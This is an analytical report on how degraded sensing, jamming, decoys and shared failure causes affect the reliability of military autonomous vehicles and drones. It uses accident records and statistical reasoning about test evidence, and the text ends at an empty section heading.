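The robot kept estimating its position in the smoke, but nobody knows how accurate those estimates were. Mukherjee and colleagues had no independent measurement in the tunnels, so they used the radar estimate as their reference in smoke. Agreement with that reference shows that the switch to radar worked, but not that the radar was right. The switch may also be slow, because the network judges 100 scans at a time, or about 20 seconds of data. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time.

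Short-range tests can understate how much mist degrades lidar. *AVD* (2026) describes a robotic wheelchair whose lidar kept 95.9 per cent of its clear-air returns in mist, 92.6 per cent in dust, and 76.6 per cent with a thin film over part of the sensor's window. In 2,025 scans it never lost its whole forward view. But the targets stood no more than about a metre away. If mist removes 5 per cent of a pulse's remaining light in every metre, the pulse loses about 10 per cent of its light on the way to a target one metre away and back, and more than 99 per cent if the target is 50 metres away.

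Dust, rain and fog are also significant problems for drones with lidar, according to *A Survey on LiDAR-based Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2025), which recommends combining lidar with radar and thermal cameras.

### Speed and rough ground

A vehicle that can't detect obstacles as far ahead has to drive more slowly so that it can stop in time. If a truck takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared on loose ground, it needs 17.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If dust cuts its clear view to 10 metres, it has to slow to about 7 metres per second. If its software does not register the shorter range, the truck will keep its speed and may hit something it detects too late.

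*AlphaTruck* (2026) limits its one-fifth-scale off-road vehicle to about 10 metres a second for two reasons. At higher speeds, the vehicle's movement smears the sensor data, which degrades the position estimate, and its sensors do not reach far enough ahead to leave time to react. Slow software reduces that time further. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) compares two programs for judging terrain. The older one took more than half a second for each update, and it planned routes straight through obstacles that it had not yet detected. The newer one took a tenth of a second. At 12 metres a second, the top speed in a 400-metre field run, the vehicle would travel more than 6 metres during one update of the older program and 1.2 metres during one update of the newer one.

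The ground is hard to classify. Otsuki and colleagues found that Autoware's standard filter classified uneven ground as obstacles with one set of thresholds and small rocks as ground with another. Even a perfect height measurement would not be enough, since a truck may be able to cross a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. Snow can hide both ruts and rocks. Darkness affects cameras more than lidar or radar, which emit their own signals. At sea, waves hide small boats in their troughs, produce radar echoes and rock the sensors.

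Field trials show that these failures have varied causes. On one long off-road run in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), people had to intervene eight times. Five times the tyres slipped on wet ground despite cautious commands, a problem that better cameras would not have prevented. Twice the vehicle failed to detect a small tree that was outside the camera's view and hidden from the lidar by the pillars of the sensor mount. Once the planning software smoothed out a series of tight turns between trees. *TravSUITE* (2026), which tested an all-terrain vehicle in snow, counted collisions separately from other interventions. The distinction matters because better planning can often free a vehicle that has stopped making progress but cannot undo a collision.

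Some trials that look demanding don't test degraded sensing. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size military buggy drove itself over rough terrain without a camera or lidar, using satellite positioning accurate to about 4 centimetres and a terrain model that the researchers had prepared in advance. This is a sensible way to test steering near the point of rolling over, but it provides no evidence about how the buggy would perform with a jammed receiver or on ground that shelling had changed since they made the model.

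### The RACER programme

The most ambitious off-road programme was RACER, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), vehicles with nobody aboard drove more than 150 miles in over 30 runs on Texas training land in late 2023, at up to 30 miles an hour. The teams had never worked there, had seen no sensor data from the area and had no practice runs, so the experiment tested driving on unfamiliar terrain more fairly than laps of a known course would. DARPA also reported that the vehicles performed equally well at night.

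DARPA named lower intervention rates as a goal of this phase but gave no rate for the experiment, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the vehicles needed help. Even if nobody had intervened, 150 miles of driving would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the vehicles needed help less than about once in 50 miles. Academic trials are usually even shorter. The all-terrain vehicle in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) drove five courses with a combined length of about 1,500 metres. Driving that distance without an intervention would show, at the same confidence, only that the vehicle needed help less than about once in 500 metres.

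RACER's last tests came closer to combat. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes a live exercise at the National Training Center in November 2025, in which soldiers playing the enemy sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. The agency says the software needs neither satellite navigation nor a pre-mapped route. Its only evidence from the exercise is a sergeant's favourable opinion. It does not report how many failures occurred or whether the other side tried to jam or deceive the vehicles.

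DARPA also says that engineers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day, which used to take weeks. This would be valuable to an army on the move, but the version used in combat may be only a day old, and almost all of the test evidence would come from earlier versions.

### Jamming, false signals and decoys

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and signals from navigation satellites are easy to jam because they are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, so the vehicle can detect the loss. A false navigation signal is more dangerous, because the receiver reports a wrong position with its normal confidence level and the vehicle steers by it. Checking the position against the gyroscopes and accelerometers exposes the error only if the disagreement is larger than those sensors' expected drift.

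Camouflage and decoys can fool the software that classifies objects. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that a drone's AI compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand, and does not understand a situation as an operator does. A good decoy exploits this by resembling the examples, while good camouflage makes a real vehicle look unlike them. Small changes that would not fool a person can also fool the software. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a speed-limit sign in most of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. They had trained that classifier themselves, so the result shows that the weakness exists but is little evidence of how often it would affect a military system with several sensors.

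A cyberattack can change the vehicle's software or data directly. Malicious code that waits for a trigger causes no failures until the trigger arrives, so even an extremely long test can record none. An enemy who captures a working drone can also search it for weaknesses without time pressure, much as engineers do with adaptive stress testing. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025), Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones to make the drones harder to study. The Department of Defense treats exploitable vulnerabilities as a separate problem for testers of autonomous systems and recommends adversarial testing among other methods.

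### One aircraft without satellites or a data link

The drone searching a stretch of coast for a mobile radar flies into a jammed area. It loses satellite navigation and its radio link within a few seconds of each other. Its engine, controls and software all still work.

The drone now estimates its position from its last satellite fix and its own measurements of acceleration and rotation. If an accelerometer has a small constant error b, the position error after t seconds is, for the first several minutes, about

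error = ½bt²

An error of 0.001 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about one ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the drone off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Gyroscope errors add to this. Over longer flights, a good aircraft navigation system may drift by roughly 2 kilometres an hour, and a cheap one by far more.

The drone can correct the drift by comparing its camera pictures with stored satellite images. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, citing Business Insider, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that some Ukrainian drones already do this. The method works well over distinct features such as harbours and road junctions, but it finds few matches over snowfields, desert and ploughed land, and none over open water.

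A false match is worse than no match, because the software will move its position estimate to the wrong place and then calculate a smaller margin of error for it. Suppose the coast has two similar river mouths 3 kilometres apart. After ten minutes without satellites, the drift in the drone's position estimate is small enough for the software to rule out the wrong one. After an hour and a half, the drift may be as large as the distance between them. The drone could get a better fix by turning towards a more distinctive part of the coast, but this would use fuel and might bring it within range of the radar it is looking for.

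The drone also has to respond to a lost link without knowing why it was lost. An enemy may be jamming it, a relay may have failed, or the drone may have turned its antenna away. Zhluktenko told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes cut the connection between Ukraine's Hornet attack drones and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. The drone's software can respond in three main ways.

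A drone that loses contact with its operators can continue its search, and it may succeed and record what it finds. But nobody can alert it to friendly aircraft entering the area or authorise it to fire. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

The drone can return, and perhaps recover its signals outside the jammed area. If the signals do not come back, a 40-minute flight home will add more than a kilometre of drift. A runway is only about 45 metres wide, so the drone will need a new position fix before it can land. If the drone always returns when jammed, an enemy who notices can end every mission with a jammer alone.

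An autonomous aircraft can land or ditch at once, which limits how far it can stray. But it needs clear ground and a reliable position fix to avoid people, and the enemy may capture it intact.

Designers set rules before the flight for what a drone should do if it loses its link, but the right response depends on where the drone is, what else is flying and why the link failed. The lost signals would have supplied most of that information. A test in which the link drops over an empty range, with satellite navigation still working, covers only the easiest case.

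### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the autonomy used against jamming is usually limited to following a target that the operator has chosen. The operator marks the target on the camera picture, and the drone's software tracks it and steers towards it if the link drops. UNIAN calls this "target lock" and reports that people still choose most targets. Michael Horowitz, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, counts greater autonomy to avoid Russian jamming among the innovations that helped Ukraine in 2026. Operators can also control a drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian drones use such cables.

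The most widely quoted figure on terminal guidance comes from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. She wrote that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, Euromaidan Press reported in March 2025. A large improvement is plausible because the software takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, where drones fly low and often lose their link to the operator.

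The size of the improvement is much less certain, because it comes from a reported estimate, not a controlled trial. The ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times, while the same article describes it as three- or four-fold. AI-guided drones made up less than 0.5 per cent of the fleet, about 10,000 of nearly 2 million contracted in 2024, and commanders may have given them to their best crews. Matlack and Gill, in a report on drone training for the London School of Economics, cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. If that is roughly right, differences between crews could explain much of the improvement. Randomly assigning the software among similar drones and crews would show how much of the improvement is due to the software.

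The figure also depends on which drones the analysts counted. If half of all drones are lost before the last kilometre and guidance brings 75 per cent of the survivors to their targets, only about 38 of every 100 launched will hit.

None of these numbers measure safety. A hit rate does not show how often a drone locked on to the wrong vehicle or drifted from a soldier to a civilian. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If all of them had terminal guidance and one in 10,000 struck the wrong object because of it, there would be 20 such strikes a month, and the hit rate would look the same.

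In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from hidden trucks and said that it had struck 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine also said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. This is a belligerent's account of its own success. It shows that the method can work, but it doesn't include the number of drones that lost their signal, so it gives no success rate.

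### The enemy sets the failure rate

Suppose a vehicle fails 0.2 times an hour on average when jammed and 0.0001 times an hour otherwise. If j is the share of hours with jamming, the average failure rate is

R = 0.2j + 0.0001(1 − j)

Suppose a vehicle fails about once every five hours when jammed, and about once every 476 hours on average in a test programme with jamming in 1 per cent of the hours. If an enemy then jams it constantly, it will fail about 95 times as often as it did in the tests.

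| Share of hours with jamming | Average hours between failures | Chance of a failure on a five-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1% (the test programme) | 476 | 1% |
| 10% | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | 17 | 26% |
| 100% | 5 | 63% |

The vehicle is the same in every row. The test average is correct for the mix of conditions the testers chose.

Testers can do better by reporting separate failure rates for jammed and unjammed hours. In 1,000 hours of this programme, they would expect about two failures in the 10 jammed hours and almost none in the other 990. Pooling these results makes the vehicle look fairly reliable and hides a serious weakness. But 10 hours is a very small sample. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle fails less than once in 100 jammed hours, testers would need about 300 jammed hours without a failure. If only 1 per cent of test hours were jammed,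 that would take about 30,000 hours of testing, so testers have to schedule jamming deliberately.

With ordinary distribution shift, analysts can then reweight the separate rates to match the expected conditions, but against an enemy they do not know the weights. Sparrow and colleagues expected the relevant distributions to be unknown for autonomous systems "even in the absence of an adversary". "Jamming" also covers many signals, strengths and directions, and an enemy will repeat whichever works best. The worst rate that an enemy can realistically sustain is therefore more informative than any average. That rate need not be as bad as the rate under constant jamming, since jammers cost money, interfere with their own side's radios and reveal their position.

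A weapon's success rate can change greatly when an enemy adapts, as happened in Ukraine with GMLRS, an American guided rocket. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, obtained from the Ukrainian armed forces. They put the rocket's hit rate at nearly 70 per cent in 2022, around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often about 8 per cent in 2025. A buyer who relied on the 2022 figure would have overestimated the rocket's success in 2025 almost ninefold. These rockets are not autonomous vehicles, but they use the same combination of satellite and inertial navigation.

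RUSI's figures for long-range Ukrainian drones are similarly low. Of 100 to 150 drones sent against a well-defended target, only about 10 reach it, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Both sets of figures include weapons that Russian air defences shot down, so neither measures losses from jamming alone. Both also come from one side in the war, and the drone figures cover only well-defended targets.

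A weapon can also become more reliable. Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty used satellite images to study where Russian glide bombs fell. Near Selidovo in 2025, the bombs hit the strips of forest where troops shelter only 1.3 times as often as random strikes would have. Near Malaya Tokmachka in 2026, the figure was roughly 2 to 3.5 times. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* cites new antennas as one of the main reasons, because they help the bombs distinguish real satellite signals from jamming. The two areas are on different parts of the front, so better reconnaissance or a different mix of targets could explain some of the change.

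The enemy can also change conditions by modifying its equipment. Russia has fitted jammers to some of its Shahed attack drones, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. An interceptor drone that worked well against older Shaheds could encounter jamming for the first time as it closes in on one of the modified drones.

Test programmes have trouble reproducing hostile or degraded conditions. The US Air Force flew a cargo plane about 1,150 miles between bases without a pilot aboard, in a trial that Shephard's *US Air Force tests the use of autonomous flying capabilities* describes as covering "austere, contested scenarios". The published results give the distance and the cargo weight, 1,200 pounds, but do not cover performance under jamming. The test office DOT&E states in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible".

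### When backups fail together

Engineers protect critical functions with backups. If two navigation systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in a million. But if the enemy disables both with a single jammer on one flight in 100, both will fail at least that often. The backup then does little to reduce the risk of losing navigation.

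This is a common-cause failure. Even a weak connection between two systems can spoil the calculation. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect by assuming that a fraction β of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If each fails with probability p, the chance of losing both is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each system has a one in 1,000 chance of failing (p), and 5 per cent of its failures come from a cause that also disables the other system (β), the chance that both fail together is about one in 20,000. That is some 50 times higher than if the systems failed independently. Adding a third system of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

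Backups that work by different physical principles do better. The smoke that blinded the lidar in the tunnel tests left the radar usable, and no radio jammer can disturb a gyroscope. But different sensors can still fail together. Two small trees stopped the off-road vehicle because its builders had mounted the camera and lidar where neither could detect them. An enemy can also attack two kinds of sensor at once, for example with smoke and radar jamming, a combination that would be very unlikely to occur naturally.

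Testing each system separately will not reveal a shared weakness. If engineers jam the satellite receiver in one test and the data link in another, the vehicle can pass both tests because the other system still works each time. Engineers also have to disable both at once and look for less obvious components or data they share, such as a power supply, a clock or a map.

### One cause, many vehicles

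The same reasoning applies to a fleet. If each of 20 drones has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a mission and the failures are independent, the commander will lose one drone per mission on average, and five or more on only about 0.3 per cent of missions. If all 20 run the same software and fail in the same conditions, the average loss is still one drone per mission, but the commander will lose the whole fleet on about one mission in 20 and nothing on the others. A commander can plan for the steady loss of single drones, but identical spares are no help when the whole fleet fails, because they would fail in the same conditions.

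Sparrow and colleagues warned in a 2018 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes, which could cause "coherent failures" across a whole force, possibly at the same moment. Human crews also share training and make similar mistakes, but they differ in experience and attention, so a decoy that fools one pilot may not fool the next. If an enemy finds a deception that works on one drone, it can use the same deception against every identical drone in the fleet.

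The failure of a shared service can stop a fleet even when nothing is wrong with the vehicles. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour during a test, according to Navy documents reviewed by Reuters (Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX*, 2026). The boats could not continue their task without the link, so their autonomy was limited in practice.

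A supplier's decision can cut off communications. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that this was already weakening Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian supply lines at long range. The institute did not expect the block to stop Russian attacks nearer the front, and Russian forces were looking for substitutes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that for the US military the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage.

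A fleet can degrade its own communications. Marine Link reports that in Navy tests in April 2025 with several boats and flying drones, Starlink had trouble carrying the data needed to control them all, and that the Navy also blamed radios and a network system from two other companies in its safety report. Each vehicle might have kept its connection on its own. The failure appeared only when enough boats went to sea together, so a test with one boat could not have revealed it, however long it ran.

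## What does the accident record of military unmanned vehicles show?

Armed forces have flown large drones for about thirty years. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the company's Predator family has flown more than 9 million hours. That is enough to measure accident rates far lower than any test programme could. But remote pilots flew most of those hours, so the record mainly concerns engines, radio links and human crews. The record for vehicles that choose their own actions is much shorter and consists mostly of individual cases.

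### Accident rates for large drones

The US Air Force reports its most serious mishaps, called Class A, as a rate per 100,000 flight hours. A mishap now counts as Class A if it kills or totally and permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs at least $2.5 million.

The MQ-1 Predator, an armed reconnaissance drone that the Air Force retired in 2018, had a poor early accident record. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) quotes a study by Tvaryanas and Thompson that compared the Predator with two crewed aircraft, the U-2 spy plane and the A-10 attack jet. *Air Force’s costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (Air Force Times, 2024) gives accident rates in later years for all the Air Force's unmanned aircraft together.

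| Fiscal years | Aircraft | What the rate counts | Per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | MQ-1 Predator | Aircraft lost | 14.2 |
| 2001–2005 | U-2 (crewed) | Aircraft lost | 3.0 |
| 2001–2005 | A-10 (crewed) | Aircraft lost | 1.6 |
| 2016 | All unmanned | Class A mishaps | 3.58 |
| 2023 | All unmanned | Class A mishaps | 2.91 |
| 2023 | All crewed | Class A mishaps | 1.18 |

The Air Force later revised the unmanned rate for 2023 to 3.40, nearly three times the crewed rate. Even so, drones have become much safer. Every accident that destroys an aircraft is a Class A mishap, so the unmanned fleet's loss rate in 2023 was at most 3.40, less than a quarter of the early Predator's.

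The early comparison rests on few crashes. Multiplying each type's loss rate by the hours it flew in those five years implies 17 or 18 lost Predators, about nine A-10s and two U-2s. The Predator's loss rate was about five times the U-2's, but with so few U-2 losses the true ratio could have been anywhere from just over one to about forty.

Jaussi and Hoffmann also object that such comparisons set a new aircraft against an established one. The Predator began the period with 17,476 flight hours, while the A-10 had nearly 3.8 million. New aircraft crash more often, with or without a pilot aboard, because engineers and crews are still finding their faults. It is fairer to compare aircraft types over their early years, and a 2008 study by Herz found that the Predator's rate was similar to that of the F-16 fighter at the same stage. Jaussi and Hoffmann took this approach in their own comparison,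 using roughly the first million flight hours of the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

The same effect makes lifetime averages misleading. If a type of drone has ten mishaps in its first 50,000 hours and three in the next 100,000, its lifetime rate is 8.7 per 100,000 hours, but its recent rate is 3. A buyer who wants to know how it will perform next year needs the recent rate.

The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, shows how slowly evidence builds up for a small fleet. In 2012 Bloomberg used military data to put its rate at about 15 accidents per 100,000 hours. By the end of fiscal 2017 it had flown only 206,974 hours, so one more mishap would have raised its lifetime rate by about 0.5 per 100,000 hours.

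Yearly figures also vary. The Air Force had nine Class A mishaps with unmanned aircraft in 2023 and three in 2025 up to 5 August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). If these are fiscal years and the drones flew as much each month in both, an unchanged accident rate would produce a fall at least this large by chance about one time in eight. The accident rate may have fallen, but it would be unwise to credit any particular safety measure.

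### What the rates leave out

The Air Force's mishap figures exclude losses caused by direct enemy action. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that by late May 2026 the service had recorded 11 Class A mishaps for the year, the lowest rate of the decade, but had lost 14 aircraft. The article points to the war in Iran in its account of these figures. Unless one accident destroyed several aircraft, at least three of the losses were not mishaps. The fleet could therefore have a low mishap rate in a year when it lost many aircraft.

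It can be hard to tell whether a drone was lost to an accident or to enemy action. A missile hit is plainly enemy action, but if a drone flies into a hill after losing satellite navigation, investigators have to decide whether somebody jammed it or its receiver failed. They may have no wreckage and no recording from after the link dropped. The Houthis and other militias have shot down several Reapers, and none of those losses would appear in the Reaper's mishap rate.

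The flight mishap rate also excludes ground accidents. The Air Force calls them "non-rate producing" and reports them separately, so a drone that burns while parked or hits a fuel truck while taxiing isn't counted in the rate. The exclusion matters more for autonomous aircraft than for remotely piloted ones if software also steers them around a crowded airfield.

The cost threshold for a Class A mishap has risen. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that it was $1 million in fiscal 2009. Jaussi and Hoffmann gave it as $2 million in 2018, and it is now $2.5 million. An accident that caused $1.5 million of damage to a drone would have been Class A in 2009 but would be Class B today. Some of the increase reflects inflation, but the number of aircraft destroyed is a better measure for comparing distant years because it doesn't depend on repair costs.

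Rates per hour also make aircraft that fly long missions look safer, because take-off and landing are risky however long the flight. The unmanned rate of 3.40 per 100,000 hours is one mishap in about 29,000 hours. If a typical flight lasts 15 hours, that is one in roughly 2,000 flights. At the crewed rate, a fighter that flies for an hour and a half at a time would have one in about 56,000 flights. These flight lengths are only illustrative, but the gap per flight is far wider than the gap per hour. A combat drone that flies fighter-length missions will take off and land many more times per 100,000 hours than a Reaper, so the Reaper's hourly rate may underestimate the drone's.

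Class A mishap rates make drones look worse than they are in one respect, because they count the loss of an empty aircraft the same as a crash that kills a crew. For example, the Air Force's loss of a $13.2 million Reaper in the Mediterranean in December 2024 was a Class A mishap, although nobody was hurt. The rates also don't measure how often drones come down near people on the ground, which would be a more useful figure for those people.

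### Mechanical, human, link and software causes

Studies of drone crashes disagree about how often human error is involved. Jaussi and Hoffmann review four of them. Williams found human factors in 67 per cent of Predator accidents from 1999 to 2003, aircraft faults in 42 per cent and maintenance problems in 17 per cent. These overlap because an accident can have several causes. Giese, Carr and Chahl found human error in 42 per cent of 52 Class A mishaps with Predators and Reapers between 2004 and 2012. An operator's mistake was the main cause in 59 per cent of the mishaps involving human error, or about a quarter of all 52. Of the other two studies, one found human factors in 79 per cent of cases and the other found crew failures in 50.5 per cent.

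These figures do not show a trend, because one study included minor mishaps and 41 near misses, others counted only the worst accidents, and "human factors" can cover a supervisor's decision as well as a pilot's slip. The figures also do not separate software or radio links from other causes, and these are the two categories that matter most for autonomy. Individual accidents are more instructive, and three of them show how unclear the categories are.

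In the Mediterranean crash, the simplest of them, the part connecting the propeller to the engine failed and the propeller came loose. Over the next 16 minutes the crew worked through checklists, shut down the engine and ditched the aircraft in the sea. The manufacturer suspected a gearbox ring with a history of excessive wear, but the Air Force never recovered the wreckage, so investigators could not establish the cause of the failure. Better decision-making software would not have saved this aircraft, but an autonomous drone would have needed software to choose where to come down in those 16 minutes.

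In June 2016 a Reaper crashed in Nevada a couple of minutes after a handover between crews. It was flying at 8,500 feet, and the new crew did not know that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. When they engaged the setting, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and used a command that turned off both the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. He reduced power, went back to his checklist without lowering the nose enough, and missed the stall warnings. The Reaper stalled and spiralled into the ground.

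Investigators attributed the crash to the pilot's priorities and his failure to recognise and correct the stall. Jaussi and Hoffmann add that a remote pilot cannot feel an aircraft slowing down or hear the air moving over it. Both explanations are fair, but the accident began when the autopilot followed a wrong altitude setting. Removing the pilot would have prevented his mistakes but not that error. Someone also has to load an autonomous aircraft's settings, and there may be nobody monitoring the aircraft when it acts on them.

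The loss of a Predator near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in March 2013 could fit almost any accident category. A weather technician advised the crew in North Dakota to leave the area by 10:00 because of an approaching front. A base then asked for support against an expected attack, and the crew and the technician agreed to keep the aircraft there for up to half an hour longer. Lightning struck the ground within 10 nautical miles of the aircraft at 9:56. The Predator turned for home at 10:28, flew into cloud at 10:35 and lost its satellite link at 10:39.

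The Air Force's investigators concluded that lightning had damaged the aircraft's electrical circuits and found no human factors under their classification scheme. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that a crew thousands of miles away might accept weather that a crew on board would avoid, but the investigators did not adopt that explanation. An analyst could classify the accident as weather, electrical damage, a lost link or a decision to stay. An autonomous drone would also have to choose between helping troops and avoiding an approaching storm, and its designers would have to decide in advance how much risk to accept.

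### The YFQ-42A crash

The best-documented loss of an aircraft built for autonomous combat happened on 6 April 2026. One of General Atomics' YFQ-42A drones crashed at about 1 p.m., shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The company announced a pause in flight tests the same day in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) and declined to guess at the cause. A spokesman, citing the lack of injuries, said that procedures and safeguards had worked as intended.

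The aircraft was a total loss. The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the accident together and traced it to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change. Ground tests continued while flights were paused. A company spokesman quoted in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) said flights resumed on 20 May.

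An autopilot needs the correct weight and centre of gravity from the moment the aircraft leaves the runway. Lift is proportional to the square of speed, so the speed an aircraft needs rises with the square root of its weight. If the software's figure for weight is 10 per cent too low, the speed it calculates will be about 5 per cent too low. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls. The further back it lies, the less stable the aircraft, and an autopilot set for a more forward position may correct too hard and make the nose swing. Just after take-off, the aircraft has little height in which to recover from either error. General Atomics' statements do not give the size of the miscalculation or explain how it led to the crash.

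The fault in the YFQ-42 mishap was in flight autonomy, not mission autonomy. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for this prototype. The Predator family's 9 million flight hours therefore provided little evidence about the new autopilot, although General Atomics built both aircraft lines.

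There is still little evidence about how well the drone's mission autonomy works. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a test in which Collins' mission software on a YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours, with what the company calls high accuracy. Even if the software never failed, a four-hour test would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less often than about once every 80 minutes, on average.

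One crash is too few to estimate precisely how often the type would have crashed without the repair. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average number of crashes over the hours flown is 0.025 to 5.57, and the upper limit is about 220 times the lower. An average of 0.025 would give a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one crash, and an average of 5.57 would give a 2.5 per cent chance of no more than one. Converting these limits into a crash rate requires the type's total flight hours, which the company did not give in its statements on the crash. The aircraft first flew in August 2025, less than eight months before the crash.

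| Total hours flown (assumed) | Simple estimate | Best case within the limits | Worst case within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 crash in 100 hours | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 18 |
| 300 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 180 |

Even the best case would be about two and a half times the Air Force's 2023 unmanned mishap rate at 300 hours, though it would be slightly below that rate at 1,000 hours. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the 2023 fleet consisted largely of mature aircraft and the calculation describes software that General Atomics has since replaced.

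The timing of the crash is more informative than the rate. A fault that causes one crash per 100,000 hours has only a 1 per cent chance of causing one in the first 1,000. Either this fault was fairly common, in which case almost any flight test programme would have found it, or it was one of many rare faults and happened to appear first. It was more likely a common fault, because every flight depends on weight and balance. Many rare faults would be much worse, since repairing one among thousands changes very little.

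Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, told Defense One that the response to the crash supported the service's approach of accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. Losing an empty prototype over a desert is better than losing a squadron in a war. The crash shows that this approach can expose a fault that appears within months, but it is not evidence that the same programme would expose one that appears once in many years of flying.

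### A helicopter, boats and ground vehicles

An autonomous vehicle can fail badly without appearing in accident statistics. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight from southern Maryland. Its software failed to follow the set procedure for a lost link, and the helicopter flew on for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control from another ground station and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault, according to a New York Times report that month.

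The helicopter came back undamaged, so a count of destroyed aircraft would miss the event. The link had to drop, which designers expect, and the lost-link procedure then had to fail as well. If a link drops once in 100 flight hours and the procedure then fails one time in 50, an aircraft will stray about once in 5,000 hours. Ordinary test flying would take a long time to reveal that. Testers could find it much sooner by cutting the link on purpose. After about 150 successes in a row, they could be 95 per cent confident that the procedure fails less than one time in 50. They would have to cut the link in different ways and at different points in the flight, because the helicopter might handle most kinds of lost link correctly and fail only in some.

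Two accidents with US Navy drone boats, which Reuters reported in August 2025, also involved software. In a test off California, one boat stalled and another ran into its side, rode up over its deck and fell back into the water. In a test some weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Its captain went into the water and was rescued. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

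Detecting a stationary boat and stopping or turning to avoid it is a basic skill for any vessel. The towing accident is harder to anticipate, because it depends on the boat's software being able to start the engines while people are treating the boat as cargo. A test plan for autonomous sailing might never include towing, even though boats spend a good deal of time under tow and in harbour, where people are usually closer to them than during a mission.

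On land, human supervision keeps some failures out of the accident record. The US Army has tested robotic vehicles with a safety observer following each one. The observer protects bystanders, but the accident count then measures the robot and the observer together. Suppose an unsupervised vehicle would hit something once in 100 hours, and the observer prevents 95 per cent of those collisions. The trial will record about one collision in 2,000 hours. If the Army then sends the same vehicle out without the observer, collisions will be 20 times as frequent.

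Testers can recover much of the lost information by logging every time the observer steps in and working out afterwards what the vehicle would have done. This takes judgement, because a nervous observer will stop a vehicle that was about to stop itself. If a trial reports only that there were no accidents, outsiders can't tell whether the vehicle drove safely or the observer prevented the accidents.

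### What the known cases can reveal about rare failures

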